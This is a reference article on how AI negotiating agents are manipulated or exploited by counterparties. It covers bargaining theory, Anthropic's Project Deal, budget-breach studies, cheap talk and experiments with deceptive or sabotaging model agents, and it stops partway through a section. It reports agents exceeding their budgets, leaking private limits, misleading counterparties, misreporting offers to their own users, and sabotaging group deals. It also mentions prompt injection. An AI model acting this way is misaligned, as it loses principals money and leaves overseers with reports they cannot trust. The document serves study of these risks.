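# Manipulation and exploitation of AI negotiating agents by the other side

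## What an AI delegate does when it bargains for someone

An AI negotiating agent is software that exchanges offers with another party for a person or an organisation and, in many designs, can accept terms for them. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. Companies use them to settle terms with suppliers, and since September 2026 consumers in the United States have been able to use one on their phones. An agent can bargain badly on its own, but the other side can also cause it to do so by lying to it, pressuring it, planting commands in a message or learning its habits, and the person who sent the agent may never find out.

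The principal is the person or group an agent bargains for. The delegate is the agent. The counterparty is the other side, which may be a human, another AI agent or both together.

### A bargain over a price

Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 40 and a buyer values it at 80. A side's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal, which here is no gain for either side. Its reservation value is the worst terms that would leave it no worse off than its outside option, which here is a price of 40 for the seller and 80 for the buyer. Both sides prefer any price between 40 and 80 to no deal, and negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement.

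A side's surplus is how much better off a deal leaves it than its outside option would. At a price *p*, the seller's surplus is *p* − 40 and the buyer's is 80 − *p*. The two add up to 40, so haggling over the price only divides a fixed amount. A price of 60 gives each side 20. A price of 75 gives the seller 35 and the buyer 5, and the buyer should still take it if nothing better is on offer. At 85 the buyer's surplus is −5, so the buyer would do better to walk away.

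Outside options can change during a negotiation. If another shop offers the buyer the same item for 65, the buyer's reservation value falls to 65 and the zone shrinks to 40–65. Paying 75 would now leave the buyer 10 worse off than buying from the other shop. So each side has a reason to hide its own reservation value and find out the other's. A seller who learns that the buyer would go to 80 can hold out for 79. A seller who convinces the buyer's delegate that the item cost 70 to make can present 75 as an even split.

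### How a language-model delegate is put together

*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The system gives the model the user's request and a context, which can include standing instructions, profile data, memory and information from third parties. The model then produces output that may contain reasoning, a reply and calls to external tools. A tool call does something outside the conversation, such as running a search, querying a database or making a payment. In a negotiation, this cycle repeats each time the counterparty answers.

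The principal provides the delegate's instructions. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 69 of the company's employees took part in a week-long market. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style, and Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing text that gives a model its role. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the delegates could not ask their principals further questions afterwards. One delegate bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. A delegate has to guess whatever its principal leaves out, and a counterparty can suggest an answer. The instructions also usually include any limit the delegate has to respect, which is what a counterparty would most like to know.

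The option to refuse belongs there too. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The organisers combined every prompt with standard text reminding the agent that it could walk away. Without a reminder like this and a figure for the worst acceptable deal, a delegate has little basis for judging whether a poor deal is still better than no deal.

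The evidence is mixed on how much the tone of the instructions matters. Some of Anthropic's participants asked for a kindly delegate, and others for hard haggling and low first offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had named. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents with warm prompts closed more deals but claimed less of the value in them, while dominant agents claimed more. Their competition was better placed to detect an effect of wording because every prompt ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each agent negotiated about 200 times. In Anthropic's market, the asking price a seller stated did affect the final price, which is a reason to give a delegate figures as well as a tone.

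The counterparty's messages go into the same context as the principal's instructions, and the delegate generates its replies from both. In one run of Project Deal, a delegate offered a folding bike at about $75. The buyer's delegate, whose principal had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, pleaded poverty, pointed to the bike's faults and proposed $55, and they closed at $65. A delegate has to take the other side's words into account to bargain at all, but this gives the counterparty a direct way to affect its next decision. The counterparty can make false claims, open with an extreme offer, tell a sad story or write text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as information. Security researchers call this last attack prompt injection.

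Tools let an agent make commitments for the person it represents, for example by paying or signing. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, sorts such systems by how much they can do alone. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 1 it carries out types of transactions that a human has approved in advance, within strict limits, and humans decide the exceptions. At Level 2 it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and humans review them periodically. At Level 3 humans set goals and constraints but don't approve individual transactions. Newer payment protocols make the higher levels practical. With one called x402, a web server answers a request with a machine-readable price, and the agent pays and repeats the request with no person involved. Several of the other protocols in the survey were still drafts or proposals in early 2026.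 The more an agent can pay or sign without a human, the more a counterparty gains from one message that successfully manipulates it, because nobody checks the result before the money moves.

Training also shapes how a delegate bargains. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare possible answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This makes the model a pleasant assistant, but the same disposition may lead it to concede too readily in a negotiation. The counterparty could then benefit without hacking any system.

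### Where such agents negotiate now

Companies first used AI delegates in procurement. Vaccaro and colleagues date Walmart's use of an automated negotiating platform from the company Pactum to 2022, before the present generation of language models, and say that it handled supplier contracts that human negotiators could not feasibly take one by one. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the published version of the competition, adds Maersk and Vodafone to the companies that use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. There is little public evidence on how those deals turn out. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's website for the claim that its bots won Walmart longer payment terms from thousands of suppliers. A vendor's website is weak evidence of how good the deals were,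 and the claim doesn't cover what the suppliers received in return.

Meta launched Muse, a widely available AI delegate for consumers, on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can fill out forms, negotiate a lower bill or a better price for a used car, and pay with a single-use card number. It asks the user before it makes a purchase. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. For purchases, this puts Muse near Level 1 on the scale of Mao and colleagues. The delegates in Project Deal were nearer Level 3 because they closed sales without human approval, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic says the Project Deal set-up is not a model for real deployment.

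So far, Muse's negotiating appears more in Meta's announcement than in independent tests. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, reports that Muse offered to phone an internet provider and ask for the retention team, the staff who can cut a price to keep a customer. Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) tested Muse on shopping, mostly at posted prices. In November, Reuters gave Muse $200 for five gifts, and the agent bought five items within budget but hit a dead end 11 times when it tried to complete a purchase. Muse had passed 10 million downloads by then. Reuters also cites Salesforce's figure of 8 percent for US shoppers who use agents to buy and another company's figure of 39 percent for China, so the gap between the countries is only roughly known.

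Some counterparties refuse to deal with these agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026) reported that Amazon blocked Muse in September and alleged that the agent appeared to capture customers' credentials without identifying itself as an AI. Shopify, which runs online shops for other merchants, became a partner instead. Retailers such as Kohl's are launching their own shopping assistants. Stewart Gloster and colleagues expect software to represent both sides in more and more exchanges.

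Project Deal is the closest look so far at how such exchanges affect the people the delegates represent. In the run that counted, the delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the real goods. Anthropic also ran parallel versions that randomly assigned each participant either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Participants nevertheless rated the deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is even. The participants were volunteers from one company and the sums were small, but those with the weaker delegate lost money without noticing,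 in a market where nobody had set out to attack anyone.

### Bargains over values

Delegates could also bargain over things other than money. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gave that name to trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one of its examples, Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty if Paul, who cares about poverty and not about animals, stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better. This reference uses the term "value bargain" for a deal over how to use resources or shape the future, made between groups with different moral or political values.

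The vocabulary of the price example carries over. Ord compares every possible deal with the default, which is what would happen without a trade, and calls a party's gain over that default its "moral surplus". His second case shows how a reservation value can come from convictions. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Instead of cancelling each other out, they could send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. If each believes that their own campaign uses money twice as well as the opposing one, each sees the two donations together as worth $500 to their own side. The deal is then worth making if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to the campaign. A delegate for Rebecca would need to get that fraction from her, since there is no market price to look up. It would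 also have to judge whether Christopher had really meant to give the $1,000. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust, and he thinks it is harder to police in moral trade than in ordinary trade, because a greengrocer was never likely to give the vegetables away.

For example, communities A and B might each control 25 units of X and 25 units of Y, where X could be hectares of wild forest and Y hectares of farmland. A believes on moral grounds that a unit of X is worth 3 and a unit of Y is worth 1. B believes the reverse. Each therefore starts with holdings that it values at 100.

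| Outcome | A holds | Worth to A | B holds | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 25 X, 25 Y | 100 | 25 X, 25 Y | 100 |
| Full trade | 50 X | 150 | 50 Y | 150 |
| Barely good for A | 34 X | 102 | 16 X, 50 Y | 166 |
| Bad for A | 30 X | 90 | 20 X, 50 Y | 170 |

Unlike haggling over a single price, this bargain can create a lot of value, because each side gives up what it cares about less. Full trade brings each community a surplus of 50. In the bad deal, A hands over all its Y for only 5 units of X, which leaves A with a surplus of −10 and B with a surplus of 70. These don't add up to a net gain of 60, because A's and B's points measure different moral views and need not share a unit. A should judge the deal only by its own points, which would be 100 without a deal and are 90 with this one.

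A loses 25 points by giving up 25 units of Y and gains 3 points for each unit of X, so its reservation value, the least it should accept in return, is 8⅓ units of X. Accepting 5 would serve A only if A valued a unit of X at least five times as much as a unit of Y. A delegate that settled for 5 therefore either had A's values badly wrong or was influenced by something other than those values. Nobody could tell which from the signed terms. The deal might even look like a success, because A ends up with more X, the good it values more.

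## Deciding whether a deal was exploitation and what it cost

The terms of a deal do not show how it came about. A buyer's delegate that pays 74 for an item worth 80 to its principal may have haggled poorly, believed a lie, given in to pressure or followed a habit the seller had learned to use. The principal needs to know which of these happened in order to fix the problem. How much the deal cost is a separate matter, because a delegate can fall for a lie without losing any money.

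### Outbargaining, deception, manipulation and exploitation

A counterparty outbargains a delegate when it gets better terms through a stronger outside option, better information or better-judged offers. It deceives the delegate when it knowingly leads the delegate to act on something false. It manipulates the delegate when it changes the delegate's decision by means other than good reasons or better terms. Successful deception is one form of manipulation, and a hidden instruction is another. A counterparty exploits a delegate when it gains from a flaw in how the delegate decides and leaves the principal worse off.

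A seller can exploit a delegate without lying. If the delegate accepts any price within its budget, a seller who learns the budget can ask for nearly all of it. Dishonesty also doesn't always lead to exploitation. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap, and in some trials told only one side both reservation values. Another model then rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness even against its own interest. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means true but misleading statements. The uninformed side leaned slightly towards believing the informed side, but still got more of the surplus. When only the seller knew both values, buyers run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 70 percent. The informed sellers apparently lowered their prices in response to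 low offers from buyers who didn't know the seller's costs. These results don't show that dishonesty is harmless, because the trials varied what each side knew, not how honest it was, and an honest seller might have earned even less.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, also found that no type of bad conduct they tracked correlated with payout. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, and recorded inaccurate statements, unfounded urgency and offers of terms outside the scope of the deal. An auditor therefore has to read a delegate's transcripts as well as check the prices.

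### Some hard cases

Suppose the seller, whose cost is 40, writes that it cannot go below 70. This is a bluff about its reservation value, and the seller has deceived the delegate if the delegate believes it. But people often overstate their limits when they haggle, and a competent delegate should give such a claim little weight. Falsely claiming that a bike's brakes work is more serious, because buyers often have to rely on the seller for facts like that. The bluff becomes exploitation if the delegate tends to believe whatever limit the other side names and pays more as a result.

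A statement can also mislead without being false. The seller might truthfully write that another buyer offered 72 but leave out that this buyer has since withdrawn. The delegate will infer that the offer still stands, which is why the seller mentioned it, so this is deception too. Refusing to reveal the item's cost is not deception, because the refusal itself shows that information is being withheld. Miceli-Barone and colleagues draw a similar line on their scale, where withholding information without lying scores a neutral 2. It is harder to classify one of their examples, in which a seller's agent with a limit of $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". The price was 51 percent above the agent's limit, but "fair" makes no definite claim about cost.

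An AI counterparty's intentions are hard to determine, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat words such as "lying" as metaphors when they apply them to models. An auditor can instead compare the information the other side's agent had with what its message would lead a reader to believe.

Threats are different because they can give the delegate a real reason to agree. A seller who truthfully says it will sell to someone else is only describing its outside option. In some of the negotiations Pan and colleagues recorded, agents threatened to turn to other buyers when the game had none, which is just a false claim. The difficult case is a seller who demands 85, says it will otherwise do the buyer 10 worth of damage, and means it. Paying leaves the buyer at −5 instead of −10, so the delegate is right to pay. The seller has coerced the principal without exploiting any mistake by the delegate.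 An auditor should count the loss from 0, where the buyer stood before the threat, because counting from −10 makes the deal look like a gain of 5. A delegate known for giving in does have an exploitable flaw, since it attracts threats that nobody would otherwise make.

A weaker model may also get a worse deal simply because it haggles badly. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), Jiaxin Pei, who studies deals between shopping agents, says that stronger agents can "exploit" weaker ones. Although poor skill is a kind of flaw and the counterparty gains from it, it is more useful to reserve "exploit" for gains from a specific, repeatable flaw, such as always splitting the difference. A counterparty can learn such a flaw and use it again, and the developer may be able to correct it, whereas an agent that is weak all round probably needs replacing. The stronger agent also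 may not be aiming at any weakness. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents modelled those preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. So a lopsided price between two models is poor evidence of exploitation unless someone can identify the flaw that produced it.

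### Two measures of loss

The baseline for measuring a loss can be either the outside option or a benchmark deal, meaning the terms that a reasonable delegate could have obtained. In the example with a cost of 40 and a value of 80, we take a price of 60 as the benchmark.

| Outcome for the buyer | Gain over no deal | Shortfall against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Pays 74 | 6 | 14 |
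| Pays 85 | −5 | 25 |
| No deal | 0 | 20 |

At a price of 74, the buyer keeps 6, which is 14 less than it would keep at 60 but still better than no deal. At 85, it would have done better to walk away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) treats these as separate failures. A delegate is "individually rational" if it never accepts a price that leaves its side worse off than no deal, but two delegates that pass this test can still get very different shares of the surplus. The buyer's share is (80 − *p*)/40, which is 50 percent at a price of 60 and 15 percent at 74.

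The last row of the table matters when averaging over many negotiations. Suppose one delegate closes ten deals at 60, while another closes two at 45 and lets the other eight collapse. The second earns more per completed deal (35 against 20) but less in total (70 against 200). For this reason, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of models that run an online business, records the rate of agreement alongside the surplus per deal. The agents that captured the most per deal in its results were also the ones that occasionally held out until a negotiation collapsed.

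Both measures take the principal's values as given, so neither is reliable if the counterparty has managed to change those values.

### Choosing a benchmark when nobody can see the surplus

The benchmark of 60 is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory. It is the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here is (80 − *p*)(*p* − 40). The product is 400 at a price of 60 and 204 at 74. When each side's gain rises or falls one for one with the price, as here, the solution is always the midpoint between the two reservation values. Researchers can calculate it because they set both values, but a principal in a real negotiation usually knows only their own.

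One way round this is to judge the deal by what the delegate could have known. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also calculate an expected midpoint from each side's beliefs about the other. If the buyer thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70, the average cost is 50 and the expected midpoint is 65. A delegate that then pays 66 has paid only 1 more than a sensible target, even if the true cost turns out to be 40. This separates bad judgement from bad luck. The principal can also report the shortfall as a range. If the cost is probably between 30 and 50, the midpoint is between 55 and 65, and paying 74 means a shortfall of 9 to 19.

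The benchmark should be set before the talks start and based on outside evidence, such as rival quotes or past prices. If the calculation uses the seller's false claim that its cost is 70, the midpoint becomes 75 and a price of 74 looks slightly favorable to the buyer.

*E-Commerce Bench* compares agents with an ideal buyer that closes every honest deal at the supplier's lowest acceptable price. By that standard, a buyer who pays 74 when the supplier would have accepted 40 has lost 34, and an even split would still count as a loss of 20. This comparison works for ranking agents but exaggerates what any one principal has lost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares its agents with a model of ideal bargainers who don't know each other's values. The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average and the ideal bargainers needed 1.25, so delay was part of the loss. The most capable models took longest.

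A price benchmark is also too narrow for a deal with several terms. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) points out that the price cancels out when the two sides' gains are added, whereas other terms can create value if one side cares about them more. Suppose faster delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 2. A delegate that gets the price down to 60 but never asks about delivery still misses 8 in joint value.

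Perhaps the best way to measure what a deal cost is to have a different delegate negotiate for the same item. If the buyer values the item at 80, and the first delegate pays 74 and the second 60, the difference in surplus is (80 − 74) − (80 − 60) = −14. The buyer's value cancels out, so nobody needs to know it. Both delegates must work under the same conditions. Pan and colleagues found that agents earned 13.7 percent more on average when they could consult a user, so a benchmark from unattended agents would be too easy to beat for an agent that had help. Comparing with one other delegate also doesn't show the worst case over opponents, which exploitability measures.

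### Weaker delegates in Project Deal

Project Deal used this method with real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic ran four copies of its employee market at the same time. Two copies, including the one that counted, used only Opus, and the other two assigned participants Opus or Haiku at random, so better sellers could not have chosen the better model. Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

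The gaps of $2.68 for sellers and $2.45 for buyers come from a regression that compares prices for the same item across all 782 agreements in the four markets. Anthropic also looked at 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold one lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and letting several interested buyers bid it up. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, a benefit that price comparisons leave out. Chance alone would rarely produce price gaps this large, but Anthropic notes that only completed sales have a price, and that the figures may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

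Simple averages for each pairing are less reliable than the regression because the pairs traded different goods, which partly accounts for the price differences. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, which looks like a strong model taking advantage of a weak one. Haiku sellers averaged $18.84 from Opus buyers and $19.69 from Haiku buyers, according to the blogger dgallitelli, who cites the study's technical appendix. On these numbers, Opus buyers paid slightly more to Haiku sellers than to Opus sellers, the reverse of the regression's result. The price data doesn't show that Opus deceived Haiku or used a particular flaw, so "outbargained" is the safest description.

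Participants nevertheless gave Opus and Haiku deals almost the same fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06, but a principal might well miss a loss of this kind. A seller who would have taken $30 for a bike and gets $38 sees the $8 gain, but not another $27 that a different delegate would have added. Participants saw the results of all four markets in the survey, but weren't told which models had represented them. They also had to judge whole bundles of purchases and sales, in which getting something they wanted could easily outweigh a few dollars.

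Still, the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* overstates the evidence when it adds that "the losers don't even notice". Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. Among the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, but the result is also consistent with a modest majority preferring Opus. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so an average near the middle can hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

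The participants were also volunteers dealing with their own colleagues, and one asked his delegate to come across as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A company that profits from every extra dollar would have more reason to look for weaknesses, so the gaps found in Project Deal may well understate what a determined counterparty could take. But real customers might complain more readily than colleagues.

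An agent's reports to its user can make a loss harder to see. In tests by Pan and colleagues, agents that had a user to talk to misinformed or wrongly pressured that user in 14.3 percent of games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a proposal to let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. It also leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing market inequalities.

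### Broken budgets and overpayment

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested what happens when agents have firm limits. They collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses, and used 50 in the main test. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o estimated. Nine models played both roles against every model, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation. The buyer's budget ranged from 120 percent of the retail price down to 80 percent of the wholesale cost.

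The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.11 percent from the retail price. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the same buyer got 17.35 percent, and total payments fell by 14.13 percent. Weaker buyers facing a DeepSeek-R1 seller paid only about 1 to 2 percent more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did.

The 14 percent is a fall in price, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. The fall in profit can be much larger. One car in the data had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. The seller would make about $3,750 at a discount of 6.11 percent and about $715, or 81 percent less, at a discount of 17.35 percent. These discounts are averages and needn't apply to this particular car.

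Some delegates also broke their instructions. Buyers run by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above their budget in 11.76 percent of negotiations, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.25 percent. No model went over when the budget was at or above the retail price, so Qwen2.5-7B must have gone over about one time in five at the three lower levels. The lowest budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal had to break one side's limit. This tested whether agents could walk away. A seller run by Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5 percent of those negotiations.

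A delegate can exceed its budget without making a loss against the outside option. Stanford HAI gives the example of a delegate that pays $900 for a $1,000 iPhone when its principal wanted to spend $500. If the phone is worth $950 to the principal, the deal creates a $50 surplus on paper, but the delegate has still spent $400 without permission.

In the reverse case, delegates stayed within budget but lost money. When the budget was 20 percent above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. Such a deal is worse than walking away, because the buyer could have paid the retail price instead. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the overpayment often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller then aimed its price at that number. This fits the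 narrower meaning of exploitation, since the seller gained from a specific flaw in the agent just by asking a question. Even when they didn't overpay, buyers with larger budgets tended to settle early, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom.

All nine models are now old, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to improve the prompts, so these error rates shouldn't be used to predict how a current delegate will behave. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the available joint surplus. They lost most of the rest through mediocre terms in otherwise sensible deals. But joint surplus doesn't measure how the parties divided it, and a delegate can help create nearly all the available value in a deal while its principal receives very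 little.

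## Handling false claims by the other side

An AI agent that believes a false claim can end up with a worse deal for its principal. The other side can misstate what an item cost, how good it is, whether anyone else has made an offer, or what it will do after the deal. The agent can't check every claim, and it would lose good deals if it believed none, so it has to decide how much to trust each one.

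### When a costless claim carries information

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct downside for the sender, it doesn't commit the sender to anything, and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, such messages can convey more information the more similar the two sides' preferences are.

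Suppose a buyer asks a supplier how much storage the buyer's business needs, on a scale from 0 to 100, where every figure is equally likely. The supplier knows the right figure but would like to sell 10 more than that. If the buyer believed exact figures, the supplier would always add 10, so the buyer can't rely on them. The supplier can still credibly say whether the need is "small" (below 30) or "large" (above 30), and the buyer then orders 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the need is exactly 30, the supplier would like to sell 40, which is 25 away from either order, so it has no preference between them. At lower needs it prefers the smaller order, and at higher needs the larger one, so it has no reason to lie. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general formula, which puts the dividing line at 50 minus twice the amount the supplier wants to oversell. If that amount is 25 or more,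 the lower range disappears and the buyer learns nothing from what the supplier says.

Most claims in a haggle over price are of this last kind. The seller gains if the buyer believes that the item cost 70 or that somebody else has offered 72, whether or not it is true. Sellers with and without a rival offer would therefore say the same thing, and a buyer who understands this ignores the claim. Economists call this outcome "babbling".

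A seller's comparison of two products can be more credible than its claim that one of them is good. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two items, earns the same on either, and faces a buyer who wants at most one. If the seller says which item is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and both sides gain. A delegate may therefore learn more by asking which of two products suits its principal better than by asking whether one is good, as long as the seller profits about equally from both.

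Many real claims are not pure cheap talk, because lying can leave the sender worse off. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to facts that a sender can withhold but not falsify. A delegate can often move an important claim towards the latter by asking for proof or a guarantee.

### How far to believe a rival offer

Take the buyer who values an item at 80, and suppose that its delegate sees a 30 percent chance that the seller has another bidder. The seller then writes that somebody has offered 72. Assume that a seller with a real offer always mentions it, and let *L* be the share of sellers without one who claim to have one anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

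P(real offer | claim) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *L*)

The delegate can pay 73 now, for a surplus of 7, or hold out for 60. If the rival offer is real, holding out loses the item. If it is fake, suppose the seller accepts 60 and the buyer gets a surplus of 20.

| Sellers without an offer who claim one | Belief after the claim | Expected surplus from holding out | Surplus from paying 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
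| 100% | 0.30 | 14.0 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 13.0 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.8 | 7 |

When a seller claims to have another offer, the delegate should hold out in a market where sellers often invent offers and pay in one where they rarely do. With these numbers, paying is better once the delegate believes the offer is real with probability above 0.65, which happens if fewer than about 23 percent of sellers without an offer would invent one.

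The estimate of *L* has to come from outside the conversation, such as from past dealings with this seller or others in the same trade. A detailed and confident message is weak evidence, since a language model can easily write one whether or not the offer exists. Repeating the claim adds no evidence, because a seller who invented the offer will readily mention it again. A delegate that applied the formula twice at *L* = 80 percent would raise its belief from 0.35 to 0.40 without new evidence.

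### How models mislead each other, and why it didn't pay

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran haggling trials in which informed agents were usually misleading. The trials had four conditions: both agents knew both reservation values, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's exact value knew the range it came from. Each of the five models bargained against a copy of itself 320 times. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both agents simultaneously sent a message and a price, and if the buyer's price reached the seller's, the deal closed at the midpoint.

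The model that judged honesty also rated each agent's credulity from 0 (ignores or questions everything) to 4 (trusts even against its own interest). A score of 2 means the agent weighs claims critically. Uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 when they faced an informed agent. When neither side knew the other's limit, most scored below 2.

With all five models, the uninformed side took most of the surplus, although game theory predicts that the informed side will. Buyers kept 58 to 70 percent of the surplus when only the seller knew both values, and sellers kept 62 to 68 percent when only the buyer knew them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the misleading claims were not credible enough to move the price, whereas the uninformed side's extreme offers contained no factual claim to doubt.

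The design also limited what a seller could gain by lying, because the price depended only on the two numbers and a buyer of rice already knew that the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10. A false cost claim might earn more if the buyer has no such range, or if the delegate tends to split the difference between the two stated limits.

Averages also hide individual cases. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a minimum of $1.32 told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered flour and time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. They agreed on $2.30, giving the seller about three quarters of the surplus. The buyer's maximum was $2.64, and in the second round it had written that it could get a loaf elsewhere for under $2.65. Revealing this may have hurt the buyer as much as the seller's lie did.

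The five models earned almost identical amounts overall, although their average honesty ranged from 1.11 to 1.36. A model that bargains against itself and nearly always closes a deal must earn about half the surplus on average, however much it lies, so these results don't show that lying is pointless.

### Training an agent on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and nothing in it encouraged deception. They used two training methods, and trained the buyer alone, the seller alone, or one model for both roles.

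Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45 percent of the surplus, and trained sellers raised it by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the method. Training also reduced honesty, by about 0.35 points for buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 for sellers. With the more aggressive seller, the average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation value, so an untrained buyer that had previously kept 63 percent of the surplus now lost money on average.

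That seller's rate of agreement also fell by 28 percentage points, and its earnings rose by only 18 percent of the surplus in the condition it had trained for. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller earned less than before training. A company that trains an agent this way and looks only at the prices of completed deals could easily think the agent is a much better negotiator than it is.

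Training affected trust unevenly. Trained sellers believed buyers less, while trained buyers believed sellers slightly more when neither knew the other's limit. Untrained buyers believed one of the two trained sellers noticeably more (by 0.46 points), but not the other. When one model learned both roles, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In one condition, the two sides' combined gains fell from 90 to 83 percent of the available surplus.

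A filter that looks for false statements might miss this kind of harm. In one example, the jointly trained seller wrote only that it wanted a fair price that benefited both parties, and asked $7.00 for salt that the buyer could get elsewhere for $6.17. They settled at $6.50. The judge gave this seller 0 for honesty, although its opening message contained no definite false claim. The judge saw the prices as well as the words, so part of the measured drop in honesty may reflect harder offers rather than more lies. The results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, in negotiations where nobody had a reputation to lose.

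### Spotting a dishonest party and acting on it

A delegate that meets the same parties again can judge them by their record. This matters most in talks among several parties, where one can pretend to want a deal while working against it.

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a building project. Each agent had secret scores for the options on five issues and a minimum total score it could accept. A deal succeeded if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the company behind the project and the ministry paying for it. When all six GPT-4 agents were willing to compromise, they succeeded in 81 percent of runs. Success fell to 63 percent when one agent was told to sabotage the talks, and to 58 percent when the saboteur was also told to isolate a particular agent. Part of the drop may come from a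 stricter test, because a deal then had to satisfy all five remaining parties instead of any five that included the company and the ministry.

The saboteur did best when its preferences matched those of the company and the ministry. The three formed a coalition against the victim, whose score in the final deal fell. Some agents recognised in their private notes that the saboteur's proposals were unlike everyone else's, but one of them still gave in to some of its demands.

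*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing and acting in models newer than GPT-4. Five parties negotiated 20 different projects in a row, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and had to give plausible reasons for its votes. The four honest parties could always have passed a deal that was good for all of them without the saboteur's vote.

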